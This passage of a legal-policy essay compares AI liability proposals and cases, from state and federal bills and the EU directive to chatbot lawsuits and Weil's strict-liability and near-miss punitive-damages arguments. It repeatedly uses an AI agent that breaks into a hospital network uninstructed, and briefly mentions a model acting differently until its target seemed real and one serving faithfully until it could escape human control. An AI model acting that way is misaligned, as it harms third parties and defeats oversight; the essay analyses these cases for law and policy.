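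Cost is harder to account for because none of the listed factors covers the cost of a precaution or the usefulness of the model, although words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" leave room for both. Suppose the monitor cost $10 million a year instead of $3 million. Under the Hand formula, the developer would not be negligent even on the hospital group's figures, because the monitor would prevent only $6 million in expected loss. Its absence would still count against the developer under section 7, while the state's ordinary risk-utility test would favour the developer. The bill doesn't specify which should prevail. At the real price of $3 million, the list probably helps the hospital group, since jurors who can't choose between the two experts would still have a statutory factor pointing towards a defect.

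The group must also prove causation. The control factor is whether a person "could have prevented the harm", which is easier to prove than that the person probably would have prevented it. But section 6 makes a defendant liable only to the extent that its conduct was a proximate cause. If the jury believed that the monitor would have stopped only a third of such break-ins, it could find the agent defective and still award no damages.

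The bill's rule on records might have helped here, but only with part of the problem. Developers must keep logs, test results, incident reports and records of who could shut the model down for at least six years after release. If a developer can't produce them, the court may draw an adverse inference, assuming that the missing records would have hurt its case. The inference applies only to the factors in section 7, which don't include causation. If the developer had no logs of the break-in because the monitor that would have created them wasn't in use, the court could infer that its controls were poor, but the hospital group could already prove that. A state's general rules on lost evidence might help more. The inference would matter most against a developer that had tested the monitor, learned how well it worked and then lost the results.

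Lost revenue depends on the state. The bill doesn't define harm, and many states refuse to award purely financial losses in product liability.

If the developer had installed the monitor and the agent had broken in anyway, most of the factors would favour the developer. The hospital group would probably bear the loss, unless the state had also passed the Institute's companion bill on strict liability. Although section 7 uses the terms of product liability, its factors mostly concern whether the developer behaved responsibly.

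Section 6 also covers the developer's customers. A business that deployed the agent could owe the hospital group the full amount if its own conduct was a proximate cause, and could then seek a contribution from the developer. Developers couldn't use contracts to make customers reimburse them, so they could no longer shift their liability to hospitals that way. That would address half of the standoff Brian Anderson described between hospitals and developers, but a hospital that used an agent would be a deployer too, and its patients could sue it under the same section.

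### Proposals in Congress

U.S. Senator Dick Durbin's AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*, 2025) would cover AI systems of any size. It would create a federal right to sue developers on four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty, and a defective condition that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be liable on the last ground even if it "exercised all possible care".

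The bill writes the Third Restatement's test for design defects, including its requirement of a reasonable alternative design, into federal law and does not list AI safety practices. Both experts accept that the monitor would have reduced the risk, so the dispute would be over whether the agent without it was "not reasonably safe", and the $6 million and $2 million estimates would be relevant again.

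The scope of the alternative-design requirement is uncertain. The clause refers to "any liability action" alleging a defective design, but then refers to the careless-design ground. A developer would argue that the requirement also applies to the strict ground, since claimants would otherwise avoid the requirement by pleading that ground.

The one exception to this requirement is a "manifestly unreasonable" design, for which the claimant need not prove that a better one existed. This could help someone harmed by model behaviour that nobody yet knows how to train out. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but courts have traditionally reserved the idea for very dangerous products with very little usefulness, so a general-purpose model with millions of satisfied users would rarely qualify.

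The AI LEAD Act also has a version of the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan favours. A jury may infer a defect, without proof of any specific one, if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes don't wholly explain it. The hospital group would say that a sound agent doesn't break into strangers' networks. The developer would answer that everyone agrees a 1.0% yearly risk remains even with the monitor, so even the best available agent could break into a network. That answer works only if the jury judges the agent against what is currently achievable.

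The bill also follows the Third Restatement in treating violation of a safety rule as proof of a defect, but compliance as only evidence against one. If a regulator required monitors, the hospital group could therefore prove a defect by showing that they were missing, without arguing about their cost.

But the hospital group might not be able to sue. The U.S. Senate bill defines a claimant as any person, including a company, and one of its headings refers to harm to a "business or consumer". However, the section that creates the right to sue gives it to the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. A developer would argue that a hospital group is not an individual, and it has a good case based on the wording.

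Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages released on 18 March 2026, would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes claims in negligence, strict liability and warranty, with the same exception for manifestly unreasonable designs. The draft expressly covers financial harm, which would remove one of the hospital group's largest obstacles. It adds a separate duty of care for chatbots and treats violations as unfair or deceptive acts under federal consumer law, so the Federal Trade Commission would help judge them. A savings clause preserves state common law, so a developer that satisfied the federal duty could still face an ordinary negligence claim.

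The duty of care that Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar in September 2026 is much narrower. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Officials would therefore weigh the risks first, before anyone was hurt, and a judge could then review their decision.

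The negotiators had published no text, so it was unclear what officials would have to consider or whether a victim could rely on the duty in a lawsuit. Cruz spoke of biological and nuclear threats, so a $400 million break-in might be too small to count. The draft would also override state AI laws, so the details matter to anyone hoping to sue under a state version of the Institute's bill.

### California's vetoed bill

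California's SB 1047 came closest to putting a list of reasonable-care factors for frontier developers into force. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Such harm included mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting among other things that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

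The final version told courts that four considerations were relevant to reasonable care but not conclusive:

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- whether the protocol was worse than, comparable to or better than those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm

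The comparison with other developers would have made industry custom a statutory factor. Since no factor was conclusive, a court could still have found the whole industry careless, as in *Hooper*, but a developer whose protocol matched those of its few competitors could have argued from the statute that it had done enough. The factor would also have rewarded developers for publishing stronger protocols than their rivals, as long as they followed them.

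SB 1047 would have done little for the hospital group, because the Attorney General would have brought the case and the duty covered only the risk of disasters above the threshold. The bill would not have required a monitor that prevented $400 million losses unless the monitor also made a $500 million loss less likely, which it might well have done. Developers would have had to consider industry best practice and guidance from bodies such as NIST, but following them would not have been a defence.

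### The European directive

The EU's product liability rules date from 1985 and were last revised in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The revised directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Liability under it is strict, so most of the argument is about what counts as a defect.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must take all circumstances into account, including:

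- the product's presentation and characteristics, such as its design, labelling and instructions
- its reasonably foreseeable use
- the effect of any ability to go on learning or to acquire new features after release
- the foreseeable effect of other products that people will use with it
- when it reached the market or, if the manufacturer kept control of it, when that control ended
- relevant safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity
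- any recall or other safety intervention
- the specific needs of the users it is meant for
- if its purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to do so

Judges have to consider these circumstances, but none is decisive. The circumstances don't include the cost of a safer design or the product's usefulness. Judges ask what safety people may expect, as American courts did under the Second Restatement before they moved to risk-utility balancing.

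The factor concerning control matters a great deal for AI. The AI LEAD Act requires a claimant to show that the product was defective at the time of sale or distribution, a test that is awkward to apply to a model that its developer hosts and changes every few weeks. A European court can judge such a model as it was when it caused the harm, because the model never left the developer's control.

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive eases this with presumptions. A court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses a court order to disclose evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary circumstances. It presumes causation when the damage is typical of the defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult,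 the claimant may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer may rebut these presumptions.

Breaking a safety rule therefore only shifts the burden of proof, whereas under the AI LEAD Act it establishes the defect. Following the rules is no defence, unless obeying a legal requirement made the product defective. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may withhold this defence. The Future of Life Institute would deny this defence to a developer that fell short of its listed practices.

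The hospital group could not claim under the directive, which compensates only natural persons and excludes property and data used for professional purposes. A patient could claim if the break-in physically injured them, perhaps because a ward lost its monitoring equipment. The patient would argue that an agent entering a network uninstructed had obviously malfunctioned. If the two experts then seemed equally convincing, the developer would lose, because it would have failed to rebut the presumption. The developer's best argument on causation, that a monitor would have prevented only a third of such losses, would also be much weaker. The patient could describe the defect as the agent's tendency to break in, which plainly caused the injury, without mentioning the monitor.

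The hospital group itself would have to rely on national fault-based law. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make those claims easier, for companies as well as individuals. It would have let courts order providers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault caused what the system did. That presumption would have helped with the gap in the hospital group's case. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

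Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the product liability directive into national law. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person can't invoke the directive directly against a private company. National judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. Where that isn't enough, the injured person may have to seek compensation from the state for its delay. Products that reached the market before the deadline remain under the 1985 rules, so European courts may apply the older test to today's models for years.

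The six texts compare as follows.

| Text | Who weighs | What the court must consider or the claimant must prove | What compliance with other rules counts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's model bill | State court, normally with a jury | Controls, protocols and testing, none decisive | No defence by itself |
| AI LEAD Act | Federal court, normally with a jury | Reasonable alternative design, unless the design is manifestly unreasonable | Evidence only, but a breach establishes a defect |
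| Blackburn draft | Courts, and the Federal Trade Commission for chatbots | Reasonable alternative design, with the same exception | State common-law claims survive |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Government officials, then a federal court | No published text | No published text |
| SB 1047 | Court, in a suit by the Attorney General | Four considerations, none conclusive | Developers had to consider guidance, but following it was no defence |
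| EU directive | National judges | All circumstances, including the nine listed | No defence unless the rule caused the defect, and a breach raises a presumption |

### Chatbot cases in American courts

While legislatures debate these lists, American judges are applying the old tests to chatbots, so far mostly to decide which claims may go forward. The fullest ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered the companies' motions to dismiss. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

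Conway held that the Character.AI app was a product, but only so far as Megan Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from the ideas or expressions in its conversations. Garcia objected to sexual messages and remarks about suicide. She also objected to the app's design, because it didn't check users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and didn't let users exclude indecent content. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Under this distinction, a claim about a missing monitor would concern design. The hospital group would have an easier case than Garcia's, because a developer could hardly describe breaking into a network as expressing an idea.

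The companies also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage, because the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. If a state passed the Institute's model bill, harmful outputs would count as part of the product, which would remove Conway's distinction between design and content, but the bill couldn't settle the constitutional question.

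Conway rejected Garcia's argument that the company had taken on a special duty to her son, because it never had custody of him. She relied instead on the general Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk, and can control it, must take precautions. She held that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app. Garcia also pleaded negligence per se under a Florida statute against simulating sexual activity online for a viewer under 16. This claim survived partly because neither side had properly argued whether the conversations met the statute's definition.

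Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as an alleged component maker, because Garcia had claimed that Google's technology and computing power went into the app. Only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed in that ruling, which Law360 covered in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. In July 2025 Conway refused to let the defendants appeal early, according to Rinkerman's *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (2026). No appeals court has therefore reviewed her reasoning. The January 2026 settlement contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

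The Raine family sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate their case with eleven others. OpenAI supported coordination, and the Raines opposed it. Murphy's order of 3 February paused all twelve cases until a coordinating judge took over and barred new motions about evidence or the adequacy of the claims in the meantime, but it did not rule on liability. The state's Judicial Council has since approved the coordination, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*, a note by some of the plaintiffs' lawyers.

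The plaintiffs' petition challenges features that a California jury might have to weigh: a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, a tendency to flatter and agree, and a design that kept conversations going. Under *Barker*, OpenAI might have to prove that the benefits of these features outweighed their risks. Four of the eight cases in the petition also plead negligence per se (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026), so some plaintiffs are already looking for a statute that would let them avoid this balancing test.

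Coordinating the cases won't produce a single answer. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in San Francisco refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role when a man killed his mother and then himself. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that the suit would proceed alongside the related state case. According to Courthouse News, the two estates bring the same claims, including defective design and failure to warn. Two juries could therefore hear much the same evidence and reach different verdicts.

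The most relevant question for the hospital group's case is what a developer owes people who never used its model. Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI in Florida over a death in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Conway's reasoning about foreseeable risk would help Joshi, but it comes from another federal district and doesn't bind her judge. It would help the hospital group more, since no human criminal stood between the agent and the network.

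*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that causation may decide many of these suits even if a court finds a duty. The hospital group has an advantage on causation because system logs may show exactly what an agent did, whereas nobody can observe how a conversation changed a person's mind.

Plaintiffs are also borrowing rules from other fields. The parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for tapering the medicine that kept her alive. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they argue that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence. If California judges followed *Brown v. Shyne*, the missing licence would prove little by itself, and the parents would still have to show that a careful doctor would not have given her that schedule.

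## The case for strict liability above a fixed threshold

A jury using any of these factor lists still has to decide whether the developer did enough. Gabriel Weil thinks this is the wrong question for frontier AI, because adequate precautions may not exist yet. *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024) criticises an early version of the bill for making developers liable only if they skipped precautions listed in the statute. A developer could follow every NIST standard and industry best practice and still release a dangerous model. The Attorney General would struggle to prove that the developer's safety plan was inadequate, since no one had thought of a better one. Weil would make developers strictly liable, at least for harm that comes from building systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable behaviour.

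### Paying without a verdict on care

Under strict liability, the developer in the hospital case would owe the $400 million whether or not it had installed the monitor, so the jury wouldn't have to choose between the two experts. The developer would instead compare the monitor's cost with its benefit before release. If its tests showed that the monitor cut the yearly risk by 1.5 percentage points, spending $3 million would save it $6 million a year in expected damages, and it would buy the monitor. If the cut were 0.5 points, the monitor would save only $2 million, and the developer wouldn't buy it. The developer is better placed than a jury to make this judgment because it has the logs and test results.

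Causation would also be simpler to prove, because the hospital group would have to show that the agent caused its loss but not that a monitor would have prevented it. The dispute between 60% and 33% would no longer matter.

Strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity a company undertakes, which economists call the activity level. Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that negligence controls the activity level badly, because courts examine how carefully a defendant acted and seldom whether it should have acted less often. Under negligence, a careful developer in the earlier example would therefore keep selling an agent that earned it $3 million a year and caused $4 million in expected harm, but it would withdraw the agent under strict liability. Which result is better depends on the size of the benefits that the developer can't charge for, which is part of what Weil and Ramakrishnan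 disagree about.

Weil does not favour fixed numbers for their own sake. He reviewed a bill that capped civil penalties at 10% of the non-labour cost of training the model, rising to 30% for repeat violations, and objected that training cost is easy to calculate but may have little to do with how dangerous a model is.

### When the developer cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it owes. Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion in damage, and according to an article in Lawfare, an AI-enabled attack on infrastructure could be even more destructive. No AI company could cover that alone. A judgment-proof company has no financial reason to reduce the part of the risk that it couldn't pay for, and victims bear the unpaid losses. Strict liability doesn't solve this, as Ramakrishnan's example of the $5 billion company showed.

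Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a disaster before it happens. In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, he argues that courts should award punitive damages in "near-miss" cases, where a system causes a smaller harm that the developer can pay for, but in a way that suggests it could easily have been catastrophic. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he describes a system that reveals its misalignment early, while the damage is limited. A system that understood its situation better might serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control.

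Suppose the developer can pay at most $20 billion. With the monitor on, its agents have a 1.0% chance each year of causing a loss like the hospital group's and a 0.01% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The table gives yearly averages.

| | Harm to everyone | Developer pays, compensation only | Developer pays, with punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital-sized loss (1.0% × $400 million) | $4 million | $4 million | $12 million |
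| Disaster (0.01% × $100 billion) | $10 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Total | $14 million | $6 million | $14 million |

A disaster would leave $80 billion unpaid, or an expected $8 million a year. To collect that $8 million a year through losses that happen in one year out of a hundred, a court would add $800 million in punitive damages to each one. The hospital group's total award would be $1.2 billion, which the developer could pay.

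Suppose a further safeguard costing $5 million a year would halve both risks, preventing an average of $7 million in harm a year. If the developer had to pay only compensation, the safeguard would save it $3 million a year, so it would not buy it. Adding punitive damages would raise that saving to the full $7 million, so the developer would buy the safeguard.

Strict liability relieves the jury of choosing between 1.5% and 2.5%, but Weil's formula requires it to estimate the 0.01%, the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the jury thought the chance was 0.1%, the punitive award would rise to $8 billion, twenty times the hospital group's loss. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the Constitution will rarely allow an award of ten times compensation or more. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless defendants, but Weil's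 formula bases them on the size of the risk.

In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes that the scheme deters large incidents only if smaller, more likely ones accompany them as warning shots. If hospital-sized losses were as rare as the disaster, each would require $80 billion in punitive damages, which nobody could collect. A developer might also prevent the small incidents without reducing the risk of disaster. For example, a filter that stopped every hospital-sized break-in but did nothing about the disaster would save the developer $12 million a year while preventing only $4 million in harm. Weil would respond by concentrating punitive damages on the kinds of small accident whose prevention also makes catastrophe less likely. Even so, he acknowledges in another LawAI piece that liability can't address some risks, such as the harm a leading lab does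 by pushing its rivals to move faster.

Some of Weil's proposals in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* would need legislation. He suggests sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, which in this example would keep the hospital group from collecting three times its loss. He also wants legislatures to announce the new liability before the first case arises, and to require developers to carry insurance that increases with a model's hazardous capabilities. An insurer would have to agree to cover the risk at a price the developer could afford, so someone more cautious than the developer would have a say in the release.

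### Calling frontier AI abnormally dangerous

Courts could impose strict liability without new legislation by treating frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, as they do blasting. Renee Henson, a law professor, argues for this in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024). Weil takes the same view under the Third Restatement's shorter test. He thinks training a model with more than 10^26 operations is plainly not an activity of common usage. He also finds it hard to deny that a system that could cause $500 million in damage, and that nobody knows how to make safe, creates a highly significant risk even when everyone is careful.

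Weil admits that this would extend the doctrine significantly, since courts have never applied it to software. Both sides can draw on the break-ins of 2026. Anthropic's tests left an internet connection open, which Judge Posner would probably have compared to a badly maintained tank car, a problem that negligence law can handle. Henson's side could point to the Mythos 5 experiment, in which the model behaved much the same until the evidence that its target was real became unambiguous. If developers can't reliably train that behaviour out, the risk resembles the risk that remains after a blaster has taken every precaution.

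A legislature can settle the question by declaration. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), the companion to the Institute's product liability bill, would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for the catastrophic harm their models cause. The Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) justifies this partly on the ground that a developer's carelessness is hard to prove, since the evidence is inside its own laboratories.

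### The model bill's triggers

The bill applies only to a company that has done a training run above 10^26 operations and also develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The threshold is in brackets in the draft, so each state can choose its own. A company below the threshold is exempt from this bill, but it can still be a frontier developer under the product liability bill if its model is capable enough. The compute threshold therefore matters far more in this bill. The two bills define a frontier model in much the same way, except that this one covers only models capable of causing catastrophic harm.

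Catastrophic harm means any of the following:

- the death of 100 or more people
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage

The bill also counts deaths and injuries from separate events, adding up those caused by all of a developer's models over any twelve months. It adds up property damage over twelve months too. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could therefore reach 100 deaths one at a time, if plaintiffs could prove that it caused them. Every bereaved family would then have a strict liability claim, though none of them could have known at the time of the death whether the total would reach 100. This is a surprisingly broad trigger for a bill about catastrophes, and it makes the developer's exposure depend on events that no single lawsuit would reveal.

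Once the trigger applies, every frontier developer that contributed to the model is liable for the whole loss. They can then divide the loss among themselves according to how much each contributed. Customers who deploy the model, cloud providers, universities and end users are exempt under this bill but remain liable under other law, and a developer can't use a contract to make them reimburse it.

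A separate clause covers open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer that releases a model's weights is strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model or of any model derived from it. This matters because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies. Despite the fixed five-year period, the clause also relies on a standard, "reasonably foreseeable", and courts have split over what that covers in gun cases.

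The cut-off is also open to dispute, because the bill's general rule has no time limit and covers every frontier developer in the chain, including one that released weights. If an open-weight model caused a disaster in its sixth year, the victims would rely on the general rule, and the developer would argue that the specific clause on open weights overrides it.

### "Significant" in the hospital case

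The hospital group's $400 million loss is well below $1 billion, and much of it may be lost revenue, which a court might not count as property damage. The group could reach $1 billion only by adding damage that the agent did to others in the same twelve months. Unless it found such victims, or the break-in led to enough deaths or injuries, the group would have to prove significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

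The bill adopts a federal definition of critical infrastructure, which covers systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy or public health. It adds assets whose disruption would have such an effect on the state. The hospital sector is clearly vital, but a single hospital group may not be, so a court would have to decide whether the disruption was significant.

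Suppose the group runs four hospitals in a city with a dozen others. Ambulances go elsewhere for two days, no patient is harmed, and most of the $400 million is lost billing and the cost of rebuilding the network. Now suppose the group runs the only trauma centre in a rural region, and the agent closes it for three weeks. The bill has no list of factors, so a judge would have to decide which facts count, such as the number of patients, the length of the closure or the availability of other hospitals. The rural group would have a good case and the city group a weak one, though both lost the same amount. Lawyers would probably argue from those facts much as they would from the factors in section 520.

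The outcome depends more on the word "significant" than on any single factor in negligence. If a court found the disruption significant, a developer with a perfect safety record could owe the full $400 million. If not, it would owe nothing under the bill, and the hospital group would have to sue for negligence, which the bill still allows. A careful developer that thought the two findings equally likely would expect to pay an average of $2 million a year, half of the $4 million expected annual loss that remains with the monitor in place. A finding of significant disruption would also remove the cap on the Attorney General's civil penalties, which is otherwise $5 million per violation. Under the bill, the jury no longer decides whether the developer took enough care, but for losses of this size a court must decide how much disruption counts as significant, and there is no precedent on that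 question.

### Federal proposals on AI agents

Members of Congress responded to the break-ins with proposals aimed at agents, but only some adopt strict liability. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Senator Hawley said that the makers of an agent should be responsible if they built it recklessly and it crashed a hospital emergency room. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) also reported that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, testified that Congress should make developers strictly liable. He warned that hacking laws may require proof of intent, a requirement written for human criminals.

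Hawley and Murphy's bill does not go that far. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), it would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage.

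For developers, this is a reasonable care test with an added knowledge requirement. It is easier to meet than the recklessness standard Hawley described at the hearing, but falls far short of what Ohm wanted. In the hospital case, the monitor would be the obvious missing safeguard, and the parties would again argue over $6 million and $2 million. After the disclosures of 2026, a frontier developer could hardly claim not to know that its agents can hack.

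The hospital group might still prefer this route because the existing Act counts revenue lost to service interruptions as a recoverable loss. But the Act also bars civil suits over negligent software design, so the amendment would need to override that bar for the new liability to have much effect in a private lawsuit.

Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act draft uses a different test. As Stanciuc describes it, developers would be strictly liable, meaning responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the draft was released in October, on the same day that the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee unveiled a separate framework for catastrophic risks. The CLAIM Act concerns harm to third parties, such as the hospital group. If it covers third-party harm of any size, the group would not need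 to prove that the disruption was significant.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the news outlet Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Liability would depend on what the model did, regardless of the developer's precautions. The hardest part of this test to apply is the word "unintended". If a developer's agent broke into a hospital, the hospital group would have a strong claim, because the developer plainly didn't intend the break-in. But if a customer had told the agent to get the hospital's data by any means, the developer could argue that the customer intended it.

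| Proposal | Test for the developer | Main dispute in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Reasonable safeguards, plus actual or expected knowledge that the agent can hack | Whether leaving out the monitor was reasonable |
| CLAIM Act draft | Liability even with reasonable care | Whether the agent caused the loss |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Whether the break-in was unintended |
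| Institute's model bill | Strict liability for catastrophic harm | Whether the disruption was significant |

### Lost benefits and other people's crimes

Weil replies to the objection about lost public benefits that frontier AI should still be profitable to build if it creates more value than harm, and that companies which don't pay for harm tend to produce innovations worth less to society. This doesn't fully answer Ramakrishnan, because developers can't collect all of the value they create. The model bill handles the objection better, because a developer that pays only for catastrophes has little reason to refuse an ordinary medical question. But the bill counts deaths over twelve months, which weakens this answer because a company with hundreds of millions of users might begin to worry about each conversation.

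Legal scholar Kevin Frazier objects that liability rules that vary from state to state would stifle innovation and hurt smaller developers. He also thinks it is too early to rely on tort law because norms for AI are still forming. Weil (2025) answers in *The Case for AI Liability* that blocking state rules would leave a regulatory vacuum. Frazier's point about norms is a stronger objection to negligence, which requires a norm of reasonable care, than to strict liability, which doesn't. The model bill exempts companies below the compute threshold, though each state could set that threshold differently.

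Another objection is that developers would pay for crimes committed by others. The Institute's example of catastrophe is a model that helps someone develop a bioweapon, and a developer would argue that this person caused the deaths. The bill rules out the defence that a model acted autonomously, but it has no equivalent clause about human criminals, so courts would have to treat this as a question of proximate cause. *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability* describes a more explicit proposal from the Legal Priorities Project, a research group, which recommended that the US Senate make developers strictly liable when attackers use their technology against critical infrastructure or to make certain weapons. The recommendation also covered malicious use of stolen models and of open weights.

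In the Alaska explosives case, thieves set off the blast and the company storing the explosives still had to pay, which is some precedent for holding developers liable for misuse. The analogy works better for stolen model weights than for a model that millions of people use lawfully. Weil thinks a developer should restrict access if it can't be confident that its model is harmless in the wrong hands, and liability for misuse would give it a reason to do so.

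### Where the threshold meets insolvency

The model bill applies to property damage of at least $1 billion, so it governs the losses that developers are least able to pay. A company that could pay $20 billion would bear all of a $5 billion loss but only a fifth of a $100 billion one. Sharing liability among the developers in the chain would increase the amount available to victims when more than one of them had worked on the AI model. The bill does not require insurance or include anything like Weil's punitive damages for near misses.

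The trigger also would not fit Weil's scheme easily. His near misses, such as the hospital case, are accidents small enough for the developer to pay for. Under the model bill, the developer would face only an ordinary negligence claim for a $400 million break-in unless the disruption was significant. A state that wanted Weil's deterrent would need to apply strict liability to smaller losses or make punitive damages available in negligence cases.

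The Future of Life Institute (2024) itself once proposed an intermediate approach in a document on the Senate's plans for AI. It recommended strict liability for the most advanced general-purpose systems and a presumption of negligence for systems that fell below that threshold but met a lower one. If the agent in the hospital case were in the lower tier, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful, as it would under the aggressive version of Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine.

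## The case for fixed compliance duties and safe harbours

Under strict liability, a developer knows that it will pay for a disaster, whatever precautions it took. Under negligence, it learns from a jury's verdict what reasonable care required. Supporters of fixed duties want legislators or experts to list the required precautions before anyone releases a model. Many also want a safe harbour for developers that take them.

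### Certainty, uniformity and disclosure

Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI companies, objects that judges and jurors who aren't experts decide what reasonable care means, and only after someone has been hurt. A juror might have to decide whether a company chose sensible tests and safeguards ten years earlier, when the field was new. By then the technology would have changed so much that the verdict would give other companies little guidance. Fathom wants experts to keep the standard of care up to date, so that developers know beforehand how to meet it.

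The hospital case can illustrate what legal uncertainty costs a developer. A developer that had bought the $3 million monitor should owe nothing in negligence for the $4 million in expected loss that remains each year. But if one jury in four would wrongly find it careless, it would expect to pay $1 million a year plus legal fees, and its investors could only guess at the chance of a wrong verdict. A safe harbour would remove that cost, and if it required the monitor, the developer would still have a reason to buy it.

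Uniformity matters because developers release the same model everywhere. By July 2026, American states had introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Londono's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework would help only if it replaced state rules, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. A list of duties is also easier to make uniform than a standard, because every state can adopt the same reporting deadline, but juries in different states won't agree on what is reasonable.

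The remaining argument is that immunity can encourage disclosure. As Ramakrishnan admits, the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for risks. Publishing a list of a model's known failures also helps future plaintiffs. Developers would have less to lose by publishing such a list if the law protected those who did.

### Illinois SB 3444

State senator Bill Cunningham introduced the broadest of these shields in February 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would cover any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. These developers would not be liable for "critical harms", meaning harms that kill or badly injure at least 100 people or destroy property worth $1 billion or more. The harm must also come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,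 or from something a model did without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

To earn the shield, a developer would have to:

- publish a safety and security protocol that summarises its tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity
- follow that protocol before releasing the model
- publish a transparency report at release, summarising its risk assessments

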